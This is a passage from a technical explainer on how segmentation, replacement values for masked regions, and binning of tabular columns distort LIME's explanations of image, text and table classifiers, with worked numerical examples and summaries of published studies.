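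Segmentation also matters for methods other than LIME. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) studied methods that explain a prediction by altering parts of an image. They found that segmentation and smoothing affected explanation quality more than the choice of method did.

Superpixels can give quite stable rankings on other images. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images, with the same superpixels but different samples each time. For the ten superpixels with the largest average coefficients, the agreement was equivalent to a rank correlation of about 0.88 between pairs of runs. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.79 for SLIC on scanned pages, because that figure covers every segment, and segments with large coefficients are the least likely to change places by chance.

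### A small code and a snowy background

In the study of scanned pages, LIME ranked the identification code first on 15 pages when the components were text boxes. With SLIC segments, it ranked the code in the top five on only 5 of those pages. This may be the study's most useful result. Earlier work had found that identification codes affected between 25% and 50% of classifiers' predictions on this collection.

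Merging the code with the surrounding paper wouldn't by itself lower the code's rank, although Telnoff and colleagues blame superpixels that do this. Under equal weights, a merged segment's coefficient is the sum of the separate segments' coefficients, so a code merged with unimportant paper would keep its full coefficient. The merged segment would rank lower only if blacking out the paper partly cancelled the effect of blacking out the code. That is plausible, since a black patch on a white page is a large change.

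Splitting could also be responsible. A code is a short line of text, and a segment boundary could easily run through it. If the network needs the whole code to recognise it, two segments would each get about half the coefficient that the code would get as one segment, and three would each get a quarter. In one example from Telnoff and colleagues, SLIC divided the code on a page between several segments. The code still had noticeable weight there, though less than with text boxes, and they think the network relied almost entirely on it.

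On the other 10 pages, the code's average rank with SLIC was about 39, and its lowest was 71. On a page with 71 segments, a segment placed at random outside the top five would have an average rank of about 38. The explanations for these pages therefore seem to contain almost no information about the code, and a user who examined the top twenty segments would probably have missed it.

The comparison favours text boxes, because the 15 pages were the ones where text boxes had ranked the code first. A fair count would also include any pages where SLIC ranked the code highly and text boxes didn't. Blacking out only the code on each page and recording how far the network's output fell would show whether the network relied on the code there. Still, the gap is large, and the results agree with earlier work that Telnoff and colleagues cite, in which standard LIME also failed to reveal the codes.

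LIME did much better when the shortcut covered a large area of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight were correct. The classifier had called a husky on snow a wolf, and a wolf without snow a husky. The students answered questions about the classifier, then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again:

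| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Superpixels suited this shortcut because snow fills whole segments, so LIME could remove it without removing the animal. The classifier was also close to a linear model. It was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, and its features came from an early neural network layer that responds to small areas of the picture. Several patches of snow could therefore each contribute to the score, so dividing the snow between segments wouldn't have made its effect disappear the way it does with the shape detector.

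The experiment had no control group, so some of the change may have come from looking at the same ten photographs a second time. Nearly half of the students had suspected that the classifier was relying on snow before they saw any explanation. A classifier that recognised wolves by a photographer's small watermark would have been a harder test and much closer to the problem of the identification codes.

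## What happens when a component is switched off?

LIME needs the black box's output for an input with parts missing, but most models can't accept such an input. A convolutional network, for example, needs a value for every pixel. LIME therefore replaces the pixels in each switched-off superpixel, and the coefficient measures how the output differs between the original part and its replacement. The public image code fills the superpixel with its own mean colour by default, but the user can choose a single fixed colour instead.

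A replacement that resembles the original component removes too little of it, while one that looks strange to the model can change the prediction for reasons unrelated to the missing component. Drawing more samples doesn't fix either problem.

### Replacements that resemble the original

A superpixel's coefficient compares the black box's average output when the superpixel is on with its average output when the superpixel is off. If the replacement is identical to the original, the coefficient is zero, however heavily the black box relies on that part of the image. Garreau and Mardaoui note that an important superpixel could get a coefficient near zero for this reason.

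Suppose a linear model multiplies the brightness of each pixel in a patch of sky by 0.004. The patch has 100 pixels with an average brightness of 0.95, so it contributes 0.38 to the score. Its coefficient depends on the replacement:

| Replacement | Brightness of each replaced pixel | Coefficient of the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | +0.38 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | +0.18 |
| Mean colour of the patch | 0.95 | 0 |
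| White | 1 | −0.02 |

The mean colour gives a coefficient of exactly zero because it preserves the superpixel's total brightness, which is all this model uses. White gives a negative coefficient because the model would score an even brighter sky higher. Each coefficient correctly compares the superpixel with its replacement, so a user can't interpret the sign without knowing what LIME replaced the superpixel with.

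The replacement colour can change the coefficients LIME assigns. Garreau and Mardaoui's shape detector returns 1 only if every pixel of a shape is brighter than a threshold. Suppose the shape lies across two superpixels. If LIME switches superpixels off by turning them black, each gets a coefficient of about 0.5. If it fills them with their mean colour instead, a superpixel whose average brightness is above the threshold still passes the test when switched off. If only one of the two is that bright, its coefficient drops to 0 and the other's rises to 1, although the detector needs bright pixels in both.

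Sokol and Flach give an example with a real photograph, which a classifier labels "Eskimo dog" with 84% probability. They divided it into 11 segments and covered all but one of them:

| Fill for the ten covered segments | Probability of "Eskimo dog" |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 84% |
| Mean colour of each segment | 78% |
| A different random colour for each segment | 56% |
| Black | 15% |

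If the effects of the ten segments were additive, their coefficients would total only 0.06 with mean colours, compared with 0.69 with black. Sokol and Flach think the random colours hid less than black because neighbouring patches in different colours leave the outlines of the segments visible. Mean colours also leave outlines, and they keep a coarse version of the picture.

To test whether this holds more generally, Sokol and Flach covered segments of ImageNet photographs and recorded Inception v3's predictions. They used SLIC to divide each photograph into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 segments and compared 11 ways to colour the covered segments: six fixed colours, the mean colour, and four methods of choosing colours at random. For each possible number of covered segments, they drew 100 random patterns. They then measured the squared difference between the network's probabilities for its original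 top class before and after covering.

The mean colour changed the predictions least, and the difference between it and the other rules grew as the segments became smaller. The results of the other ten rules differed little from one another. Sokol and Flach had found the same thing in an earlier version of the experiment, which used 100 photographs, eight colouring rules and 20 patterns per step.

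Smaller segments make the problem worse because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. A single-pixel segment would already match its mean colour, so switching it off would change nothing. The problem is probably at least as large under LIME's default settings, because LIME often works with 60 or 70 superpixels, more than the experiment's maximum of 40, and quick shift groups pixels partly by colour. Sokol and Flach expect the problem to be especially bad for blurred backgrounds, such as those in portraits.

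They also use this result to question the study of wolves and huskies. The mean colour of a patch of snow is off-white, so a snowy superpixel looks almost the same after LIME switches it off, and its coefficient should be close to zero. This is a good reason to worry that LIME's default settings could miss a classifier's reliance on snow, but a weaker objection to the published study, whose explanations did point to the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues also describe switched-off superpixels as greyed out in their 2016 paper, and grey would have covered the snow more effectively than its mean colour.

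Sokol and Flach conclude that users should avoid the mean colour. Their experiment supports this, but it gives less evidence about whether black or any other fixed colour is a good replacement. A large squared difference shows only that the prediction changed. The fill may have hidden the evidence for a dog, or it may have made the picture look like something else.

### Replacements that change the prediction by themselves

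The fixed colour that replaces a switched-off component can be evidence for a class. Sokol and Flach mention blue, which a classifier may associate with the sky or water, and they regard the choice of a neutral colour as an open question. The arrangement of the replaced patches can also be evidence, since black squares scattered over a photograph look a little like a crossword.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the resulting distortion missingness bias. They blacked out 16 × 16 pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded the predictions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network. When a quarter of the picture was black, most of the changed predictions had little to do with the original ones. The predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", when half of each picture was black.

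The loss of evidence doesn't fully explain these errors, because the network also changed its predictions quickly when Jain and colleagues removed the least important patches first. They estimated importance from how sensitive ResNet-50 was to each patch, which is only a rough guide. Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour or with random colours gave similar results to filling them with black. Blurring the patches caused less bias, but a blurred patch keeps some of the original information.

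LIME switches off about half of the superpixels in a typical image sample, so it relies on the network's behaviour in the range where these problems are severe. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) examined 100,000 LIME samples from 200 photographs, with switched-off superpixels replaced by grey. The classifier labelled about 20.5% of the samples "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a kind of mushroom). These three labels would have made up 0.3% if the classifier had used its 1,000 classes equally often.

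Suppose each grey patch lowers the probability of "dog" by 0.01, whatever it covers, and these effects add up. Every superpixel's coefficient then rises by 0.01, including those of empty background. A superpixel whose content counts slightly against "dog", and which would otherwise have a coefficient of −0.005, would get +0.005 and appear as evidence for it. The ranking of superpixels would stay the same, but it could change if some patches affected the probability more than others, for instance because they were larger.

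The choice of replacement colour can apparently have a large effect on the ranking. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight colours, including black, white, red and blue, and compared the highest-ranked patches for all 28 pairs. For ResNet-50, explanations with different colours agreed barely more than random ones would. Some of this disagreement may be sampling noise, since LIME had only 1,000 samples for 196 patches, and the comparison doesn't include repeated runs with the same colour. In Sokol and Flach's experiment, the fixed colours had nearly the same effect on average. This doesn't contradict Jain and colleagues, because two colours can lower a prediction equally on average and still lead to different rankings for each photograph.

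Jain and colleagues also blacked out the highest-ranked patches to see how quickly the prediction changed. For ResNet-50, LIME's ranking did no better than a random one. However, this test has the same flaw as the explanation it checks. If a few black patches anywhere in the image can change the prediction, even a perfect ranking would do no better than a random one.

In medicine, such errors could hide important evidence. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a network correctly classified as containing a tumour. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, masking moved the predictions towards "healthy" even when it spared the central area most likely to contain the tumour.

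A model's behaviour on artificial samples need not match its behaviour on real inputs, so someone could also make its explanations misleading on purpose.

### Filling the gap with plausible content

Agarwal and Nguyen try to make the samples more realistic. Their method, LIME-G, works like LIME except that it fills the switched-off superpixels with the output of an in-filler, a neural network trained to complete pictures with missing areas. The in-filler works from the rest of the picture, so it might replace a dog on a lawn with more lawn.

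They first tested how well different fills remove an object. In 1,000 photographs of birds, they replaced the whole bird and asked a classifier to identify the species:

| Fill for the area of the bird | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| In-filling | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

In-filling removed more of the evidence than blur or grey, which leave the bird's outline visible. Random noise removed the most by this measure but looks the least natural, so the fill that hides the most evidence isn't necessarily the best for an explanation.

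LIME-G's explanations were also more repeatable. Agarwal and Nguyen ran both methods five times on each of 1,000 photographs, with 500 new samples each time, and LIME-G's results were more alike across runs on all three similarity measures. Its advantage was about three times as large with 150 superpixels as with 50.

One photograph of a kuvasz, a white dog, suggests why. The classifier gave nearly every grey-patched sample a probability close to zero, whichever superpixels were missing. LIME therefore had little variation to fit, and its explanations changed between runs. The in-filled samples often kept a high probability unless the dog's eye was missing, and LIME-G consistently highlighted the eye. Here a poor replacement value caused sampling noise as well as component bias.

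The improvement in accuracy was smaller. Agarwal and Nguyen drew a box around the highlighted area and counted how often it failed to match a box around the object. The error rate fell from 28.05% with LIME to 26.55% with LIME-G. Like the overlap scores for the malaria images, this is only weak evidence about what the classifier uses. The deletion score, where lower is better, is more informative. It fell from 0.136 to 0.117 on ImageNet, where a random ranking scored 0.208, and from 0.192 to 0.158 on a set of photographs of places. This test blanks out pixels instead of in-filling them, so it didn't obviously favour LIME-G.

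These scores seem to conflict with Jain and colleagues' finding that LIME did no better than a random ranking, since both studies tested LIME on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. But Agarwal and Nguyen used about 50 superpixels instead of 196 small patches, which probably gave less noisy coefficients. They also averaged the probabilities instead of counting changed predictions, so their test could detect smaller differences.

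In-filling can also have the same problem as mean colours. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, the in-filler completed a partly covered freight car. If it replaces a missing wheel with another wheel, the prediction barely changes and the wheel gets a coefficient near zero. A small coefficient could then mean either that the classifier doesn't use the wheel or that the in-filler can reconstruct it from the rest of the car.

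This problem probably affects LIME more than it affected the bird experiment. That experiment removed the whole bird, whereas LIME switches superpixels off independently. An object that covers ten superpixels disappears completely in only about one sample in 1,000, so the in-filler nearly always has part of the object to extend. In a separate test, the in-filler had to create a background from the bird alone and put feathers and beaks in it. Agarwal and Nguyen found that LIME's explanations were more repeatable than LIME-G's for many photographs of birds and medium-sized objects, but less repeatable for scenes, close-ups and tiny objects.

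In-filling also takes time. Agarwal and Nguyen report 0.2 seconds per picture on a graphics processor, so 1,000 samples would take more than three minutes. On an ordinary processor, at 1.5 seconds each, they would take 25 minutes. The user also needs an in-filler trained on similar images, and the explanation will partly reflect how that in-filler tends to fill gaps.

### Changing the model instead of the replacement

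Some models can leave out part of an image without putting anything in its place. A vision transformer divides a picture into square patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that records the patch's content and position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues could drop the tokens for the missing parts.

With this change, the small vision transformer in the study kept its original prediction even when large parts of the picture were missing. When its prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. Removing the patches that LIME ranked highest also changed the prediction faster than removing random ones, a test that LIME's explanations of ResNet-50 had failed. The explanations don't depend on a replacement colour because none is used, but they could still be incorrect.

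Dropping tokens requires access to the model's internals, which LIME was designed to work without. A user who can only submit images has to paint over the patches instead. Even then, Jain and colleagues found less bias in the transformer than in ResNet-50. This may not hold for every transformer, because in Sridhar and colleagues' example, a vision transformer missed the visible tumour when patches of the image were blacked out.

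Superpixels also don't line up with the square patches. Jain and colleagues drop every token that a missing superpixel touches, which they describe as removing a slightly larger region. For small superpixels, the region can be much larger. A square superpixel of 20 × 20 pixels touches four to nine patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so switching off its 400 pixels removes 1,024 to 2,304 pixels. The coefficient then includes the effect of neighbouring superpixels.

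For convolutional networks, Jain and colleagues tried retraining with half of the patches blacked out at random. ResNet-50 then changed its predictions much less when patches were missing, and LIME's explanations did better than random rankings. But retraining produces a different model, whose explanations may not apply to the original, so this approach makes most sense for someone willing to use the retrained model. Retraining also took about 20 hours on four graphics processors for a network that is small by current standards.

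Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheaper correction called MCal, which leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its outputs. It works on the logits, the raw class scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. If $z$ is the list of logits for a masked input, MCal replaces it with

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ is a list of constants. Sridhar and colleagues choose both so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the model's own prediction for the complete input. This problem has no false optima, so repeated fits should give essentially the same correction. They also recommend fitting separate corrections for different shares of missing input, because the bias usually grows with the share.

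A two-class example shows how such a correction could help LIME. Suppose switching a superpixel on raises the difference between the "tumour" and "healthy" logits from −2 to +2. The probability of a tumour rises from 0.12 to 0.88, an effect of 0.76. If masking elsewhere in the scan lowers the difference by 6 in every sample, the same superpixel raises it from −8 to −4, and the probability rises only from 0.0003 to 0.018. Adding 6 back would restore the original effect. Fitting LIME's surrogate to the difference in logits would work equally well here, because the effect is 4 with or without the shift. MCal would be more useful when the distortion also changes the scale of the logits or mixes several classes.

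Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and complete inputs:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

where $p_c$ is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class $c$ and $q_c$ is the share of masked inputs. If a model calls half of the complete scans healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is $0.9\log 1.8 + 0.1\log 0.2 \approx 0.37$. It is zero when the shares are the same.

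By this measure, MCal often did better than retraining or modifying the model on medical images, exam questions and tables, although retraining did better on the brain scans. Simple replacements, such as the dataset's average colour, gave inconsistent results. LIME's explanations of the corrected model also ranked the important parts of the brain scans better, in a test of whether those parts alone could preserve the model's confidence.

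These results are encouraging, but the measure is lenient because it depends only on the totals. After masking, a model could label half of the healthy patients as sick and half of the sick ones as healthy, and still have a bias of zero. The training target is also questionable. When the mask covers the tumour, MCal is still trained with "tumour" as the right answer, although a good explanation depends on the prediction changing in that case. Retraining on masked inputs has the same drawback if the labels stay the same. An output correction has no access to the image, so it probably does less harm here than full retraining could.

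MCal also needs the logits, which many commercial models don't provide. With 1,000 classes, the full matrix has a million entries, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that it may fit the training examples too closely.

### Deleted and masked words

Text is an easier case because most text classifiers accept inputs of any length, so LIME can remove a word without replacing it. Sokol and Flach see this as an advantage over images. But the remaining text can still be unlike anything in the training data. Few reviewers would write "Slow but thriller", for example, and a sample with half of its words missing may be barely readable. Deletion also shifts the positions of all later words.

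LIME's placeholder, "UNKWORDZ", avoids this shift, but a language model processes it as part of the text. Sridhar and colleagues used a similar placeholder, "UNKWORDS", with a Llama model that answered medical exam questions. Even after they fine-tuned the model on masked questions, its bias was 0.17 on one set and 0.15 on another, while retrained image models stayed below 0.03. Part of the difference may be that an exam question with many words missing often has no clear answer, so the model has to guess and may favour one option.

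## How does binning bias explanations of tabular data?

Most models for tables need a value in every column, so LIME can't switch a component off by deleting it. For a numerical column, the component is the range that contains the case's value, and LIME switches it off by substituting a value from another range. An explanation might include the line "42 < age ≤ 57: +0.08". By default, the ranges depend only on the training data, so the black box's output may change sharply within a range and barely change at a boundary.

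### How tabular LIME draws its samples

Suppose a model scores loan applications, and we want to explain its score for a 45-year-old applicant. LIME first divides each numerical column into four ranges, or bins, at its quartiles. If the boundaries for age are 30, 42 and 57, the applicant's component for age is "between 42 and 57".

To build a sample, the public code, as copied in *lime tabular*, treats each column separately. For age, it picks one of the four bins at random, in proportion to each bin's share of the training data. It records 1 if it picked the applicant's bin and 0 otherwise. It then draws an age from the chosen bin, perhaps 51 if it recorded a 1 or 63 if it recorded a 0. For a categorical column, such as marital status, it draws a category in proportion to its frequency and records whether it matches the applicant's.

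After doing this for every column, the code has a complete artificial applicant to send to the black box. By default it uses 5,000 rows, and the first is the real applicant. It then weights the rows and fits the surrogate by the general procedure, with the ones and zeros as the surrogate's inputs.

A component that is on keeps the original word in a text, but in a table it keeps only the range containing the original value. LIME draws a new value from that range, so an applicant aged 45 may become 51 with the age component still on. Sokol and colleagues identify this redrawing as an extra source of randomness. Each on/off vector for a text or image produces exactly one altered input, but a vector for a table can produce many different rows.

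How LIME draws a value within a bin depends on the version. LIME's *Releases* page records a change to a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve cut off at the edges of the bin. Its centre and spread come from the training values in that bin. The R version instead draws uniformly between the bin's limits by default, according to Gruber's *LIME and Sampling*.

Few of these samples closely resemble the applicant. Each numerical component is on in only about a quarter of them, so with ten numerical columns a typical sample shares two or three bins with the applicant. Only about 2 of the 5,000 samples would share eight or more. The proximity weights do little to correct this. LIME's default bandwidth, according to its documentation, is $0.75\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ columns. With that bandwidth, a sample with every component off gets a weight of 0.41, and a sample with three quarters of them off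 gets 0.51.

### What the ones and zeros leave out

The conversion loses information twice. Binning treats all values within a range as identical, so ages 43 and 56 become the same component. Recording only ones and zeros then merges the other three ranges into a single "off". If the food being explained has 70 grams of sugar per 100 grams and its bin runs from 40 to 80, both a sugar-free food and pure sugar count as off.

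Sokol and Flach illustrate the second loss with two columns of three bins each. The bins divide the data into nine rectangular cells, but only four on/off vectors represent them. One vector stands for the case's own cell, two stand for two cells each, and the vector with both components off stands for the remaining four. With ten columns of four bins, about a million cells share 1,024 vectors. Even if the bins follow the black box's behaviour closely, the surrogate can't distinguish cells that have the same vector.

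### A threshold inside a bin

Suppose the values of a column $x$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the quartile boundaries are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The black box returns 1 when $x$ exceeds 0.625 and 0 otherwise. It therefore returns 0 at $x = 0.60$ and 1 at $x = 0.65$, but both values fall in the third bin.

With one column, the coefficient is the mean output with the component on minus the mean output with it off:

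| Bin containing the case | Mean output, on | Mean output, off | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.33 | +0.17 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1 | 0.17 | +0.83 |

Half of the third bin lies above the threshold, so its mean output is 0.50. The other three bins have means of 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.33. Both cases get a coefficient of $0.50 - 0.33 = +0.17$ and a surrogate output of 0.50, although the black box gives them opposite predictions. The explanation would list "0.5 < x ≤ 0.75" as evidence for class 1 even for the case that the black box put in class 0.

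This example assumes equal weights, unlimited samples, no ridge penalty and a black box that uses only one column. Most of these simplifications matter little. With a single column, all "on" samples share one weight and all "off" samples share another, so LIME's default weights would leave both means unchanged. The truncated normal distribution would also put half of the third bin's values above 0.625, because it is symmetrical within that bin. Adding columns would matter only if the effect of $x$ depended on them.

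Finer bins narrow the range over which this problem occurs but don't remove it. LIME also offers ten bins per column, which would separate 0.60 from 0.65. But cases at 0.61 and 0.65 would still share a bin, and both would get $0.75 - 0.33 = +0.42$.

The surrogate's $R^2$ is only 0.02, so a user could tell from the local fidelity that something is wrong, unlike in some of the image examples. But low values are common with binned columns, even when the black box is very simple. If the black box just returns $x$, a straight line would fit it perfectly, but the binned surrogate has an $R^2$ of 0.06 for cases in the two middle bins and 0.56 for cases in the outer two. A user who saw 0.06 couldn't tell whether the black box was complicated or the bins were too coarse.

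### Exact results for tabular LIME

Garreau and von Luxburg show that the same behaviour occurs with any number of columns. For any black box with bounded outputs, they derive the value that each coefficient approaches as the number of samples grows. With $p$ equally likely bins per column and equal sample weights, it is

$$\beta_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid x_j \text{ in the case's bin}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\big]\Big)$$

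In the threshold example, $p$ is 4, the mean output in the case's bin is 0.50, and the overall mean is 0.375, so the coefficient is $\frac{4}{3} \times 0.125 = 0.17$. Multiplying by $p/(p-1)$ converts the difference from the overall mean into the difference from the mean of the other bins.

LIME uses a case's exact value only to find the right bin, and everything it draws afterwards depends on the bins. The first of the 5,000 rows is an exception because it contains the real case, but a single row has little effect. Two cases that fall in the same bin in every column therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this with a model trained on wine data. They explained one case, then explained random points from the same bins, and could not distinguish the results.

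With ten columns, few real rows will share all ten bins. But if the black box adds up a separate effect for each column, a column's coefficient depends only on which of its bins the case falls in. All applicants aged between 42 and 57 would then get the same coefficient for age, whatever their other details.

The analysis makes the same assumptions about the surrogate as the theorem for images, and requires all columns to be numerical. It does not cover cases outside the range of the training data. Gruber reports that the R version puts such a case in the nearest outer bin, so an income ten times higher than any in the training data would get the same component as an ordinary high income.

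As with images, the theorem requires too many samples for its guarantee to be useful. With ten columns and outputs between 0 and 1, it requires about $10^{20}$ samples to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability. In practice, the formulas closely matched 100 runs of LIME with 5,000 samples each.

### When bins hide a linear effect

Garreau and von Luxburg also derive explicit formulas for LIME's coefficients for several kinds of black box, including linear models, Gaussian kernels and decision trees. The results for decision trees extend to random forests by additivity. If a black box ignores a column, that column's coefficient is zero.

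For a linear model that multiplies column $j$ by a slope $\lambda_j$, the coefficient is

$$\beta_j = \lambda_j\,\big(\text{mean of } x_j \text{ in the case's bin} - \text{mean of } x_j \text{ over the other bins}\big)$$

where each of the other bins counts equally. The coefficient is proportional to the slope, as one would hope. The number it is multiplied by, however, depends on the position of the bins.

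If the black box returns $x$ itself and $x$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the four quartile bins get coefficients of −0.50, −0.17, +0.17 and +0.50. The output changes by only 0.02 between $x = 0.49$ and $x = 0.51$, but the coefficient jumps from −0.17 to +0.17. KernelSHAP, which uses the exact value, would give −0.01 and +0.01 at these two points. LIME's coefficients are therefore very stable within a bin and can change abruptly at its edges. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest this could explain why other researchers found large changes in LIME's explanations after small changes to the input.

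With five equal bins, a case at $x = 0.51$ falls in the middle bin, between 0.4 and 0.6. The mean of that bin is 0.5, and the means of the other four (0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9) also average 0.5. The coefficient is therefore exactly zero, and it would still be zero if the slope were 100. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this with a linear model of ten columns, each spread evenly between −10 and 10. Changing from four bins to five reduced all ten coefficients for the same case to nearly zero, so a user would conclude that the model ignored every column.

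Zero is in a sense a reasonable answer, because a middling value gives a higher output than some alternatives and a lower output than others. But the user sees the same zero for a column that the model doesn't use. This cancellation doesn't depend on the bandwidth, so changing the proximity weights wouldn't fix it.

### Effects from distant parts of the table

Tabular LIME can also report an effect that doesn't exist near the case. Suppose a model returns 1 for applicants in both the oldest quarter and the highest-earning quarter, and 0 for everyone else. An applicant in the oldest quarter but the lowest-earning quarter would get 0 at any age.

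With equal weights, a quarter of the samples that have the age component on also have a top-quarter income, so their mean output is 0.25. The mean output is 0 when the age component is off, so age gets a coefficient of +0.25, the same as it would for an applicant with a high income. LIME's default weights lower the coefficient to 0.22 for the low earner and raise it to 0.34 for the high earner, which only partly distinguishes the two applicants.

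Garreau and von Luxburg call such effects artefacts and trace them to how LIME measures distance. LIME counts the columns in which a sample falls outside the case's bin, but ignores how far outside it falls. A sample that matches the applicant's age differs in one column out of two whether its income is 20 times higher or barely across a bin boundary. They suggest a distance that uses the actual values, and expect the problem to be less visible in tables with many columns.

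The linear surrogate is also partly responsible, because it has no term for the combination of age and income.

### The number of samples in each cell

Sokol and Flach work out how a linear surrogate's coefficients depend on the samples when there are two components and equal weights. Suppose that of $N$ samples, $n_{11}$ have both components on, $n_{10}$ have only the first on, $n_{01}$ have only the second on, and $n_{00}$ have both off. Then $n_1 = n_{11} + n_{10}$ samples have the first component on, and $n_2 = n_{11} + n_{01}$ have the second on.

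The surrogate is $g = \beta_0 + \beta_1 z'_1 + \beta_2 z'_2$. Least squares chooses the three numbers that make the derivatives of the squared error zero. After dividing each equation by the number of samples it covers, this gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
\beta_0 + \frac{n_1}{N}\,\beta_1 + \frac{n_2}{N}\,\beta_2 &= \bar{y} \\
\beta_0 + \beta_1 + \frac{n_{11}}{n_1}\,\beta_2 &= \bar{y}_1 \\
\beta_0 + \frac{n_{11}}{n_2}\,\beta_1 + \beta_2 &= \bar{y}_2
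\end{aligned}
$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the black box's mean output over all samples, and $\bar{y}_1$ and $\bar{y}_2$ are its means over the samples with the first and second component on. Each equation requires the surrogate's average to match the black box's average over one group of samples. The counts appear on the left, and they also affect the averages on the right.

Suppose the black box's mean output is 0.2 with both components on, 0.8 with only the first on, 0.6 with only the second on, and 0.4 with both off. Switching on the first component raises the output by 0.4 if the second is off, but lowers it by 0.4 if the second is on. Here are the first component's coefficients for three different sets of 400 samples:

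| Both on | Only first on | Only second on | Both off | Coefficient of first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 25 | 75 | 75 | 225 | +0.20 |
| 225 | 75 | 75 | 25 | −0.20 |

For the second row, the overall mean is 0.50 and the mean with the first component on is 0.65. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $0.75\beta_1 = 0.15$, so $\beta_1 = 0.20$. All three rows of the table have the same mean output in each cell, but the sign of the coefficient depends on how many samples fall in each cell.

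Quartile bins produce roughly the proportions in the second row. The code draws bins by their frequency, so the third row could come from custom bins that each contain three quarters of the training data. Sokol and Flach warn that someone could manipulate an explanation this way without changing the black box. The public code makes this fairly easy because it accepts a list of frequencies in place of the training data.

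They also claim that samples with both components off affect only the intercept, $\beta_0$. This is true of a surrogate without an intercept, where the first equation disappears, but LIME's surrogate has an intercept. In the second row of the table, raising the mean output of the "both off" samples from 0.4 to 0.8 changes the first component's coefficient from +0.20 to −0.10.

A related conclusion by Sokol and Flach holds up better. Because LIME merges all the bins that don't contain the case, they see little benefit in more than three bins per column and regard the two boundaries around the case as the most important. In the threshold example, merging the two lowest bins leaves the coefficient at +0.17, because the code would draw the merged bin twice as often as either original bin.

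### Combinations that can't exist

LIME draws each column separately, so, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out, its samples don't preserve even strong correlations in the training data. One sample in 16 pairs an age from the youngest quarter of applicants with experience from the most experienced quarter, and might describe a 22-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Gruber adds that separate draws can also produce impossible combinations of categories.

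The black box still returns a score for such a row, but nothing in its training constrained that score. In an invented and extreme example, every applicant is in the same quarter for age and for experience. Only the four bold combinations exist, and the model's score rises along them from 0.2 to 0.8:

| Age | Least experience | Second quarter | Third quarter | Most experience | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
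| Youngest quarter | **0.2** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Second quarter | 0 | **0.4** | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Third quarter | 0 | 0 | **0.6** | 1 | 0.40 |
| Oldest quarter | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0.8** | 0.20 |

Three quarters of LIME's samples are impossible applicants. If all samples are weighted equally, the age coefficient for a real applicant in the oldest quarter is $0.20 - 0.60 = -0.40$, even though the oldest real applicants have the highest scores. The coefficient correctly describes how the model responds when age changes and experience doesn't, but the applicants this change would produce don't exist.

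Real columns are rarely this closely related, and the damage depends on how the black box behaves on unfamiliar rows. Gruber warns that unrealistic samples could make an explanation untrustworthy even when the surrogate fits well, but reports no such problem in the experiments for *LIME and Sampling*. Most of the models there apparently behaved smoothly where data were scarce. The R version can also draw numbers from a normal curve or from a smoothed estimate of the data's distribution, but neither method helps with unrealistic samples, because both also treat each column separately.

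### Bins learned by decision trees

Sokol and Flach propose choosing the bins with a decision tree trained on the black box's predictions. A tree repeatedly splits the data at the boundary that makes the predictions on each side most uniform. In the threshold example, it would split at 0.625. With only two bins, $x = 0.60$ would get a coefficient of −1 and $x = 0.65$ would get +1, and the surrogate would fit perfectly.

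They also recommend making new bins for each case. They argue that using one set of bins for a whole table is like dividing one photograph into superpixels and then applying the same outlines to unrelated pictures.

They compared trees with quartile bins on two classification datasets (wines and breast cancer) and two regression datasets (Boston house prices and diabetes progression). For each way of dividing the data, they measured how uniform the target was within each cell. For regression, the score was the mean squared distance from the cell's average, so lower was better. They measured this both across each whole dataset and within the neighbourhood of each row, which they defined as all rows within 30% of the largest distance between any two rows.

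The following table gives the number of cells at which the tree overtook the quartile bins:

| Data | Cells in the tree | Occupied quartile cells |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, whole dataset | 80 | 441 |
| Housing, neighbourhoods | 64 | 337 |
| Diabetes, whole dataset | 224 | 428 |
| Diabetes, neighbourhoods | 112 | 245 |

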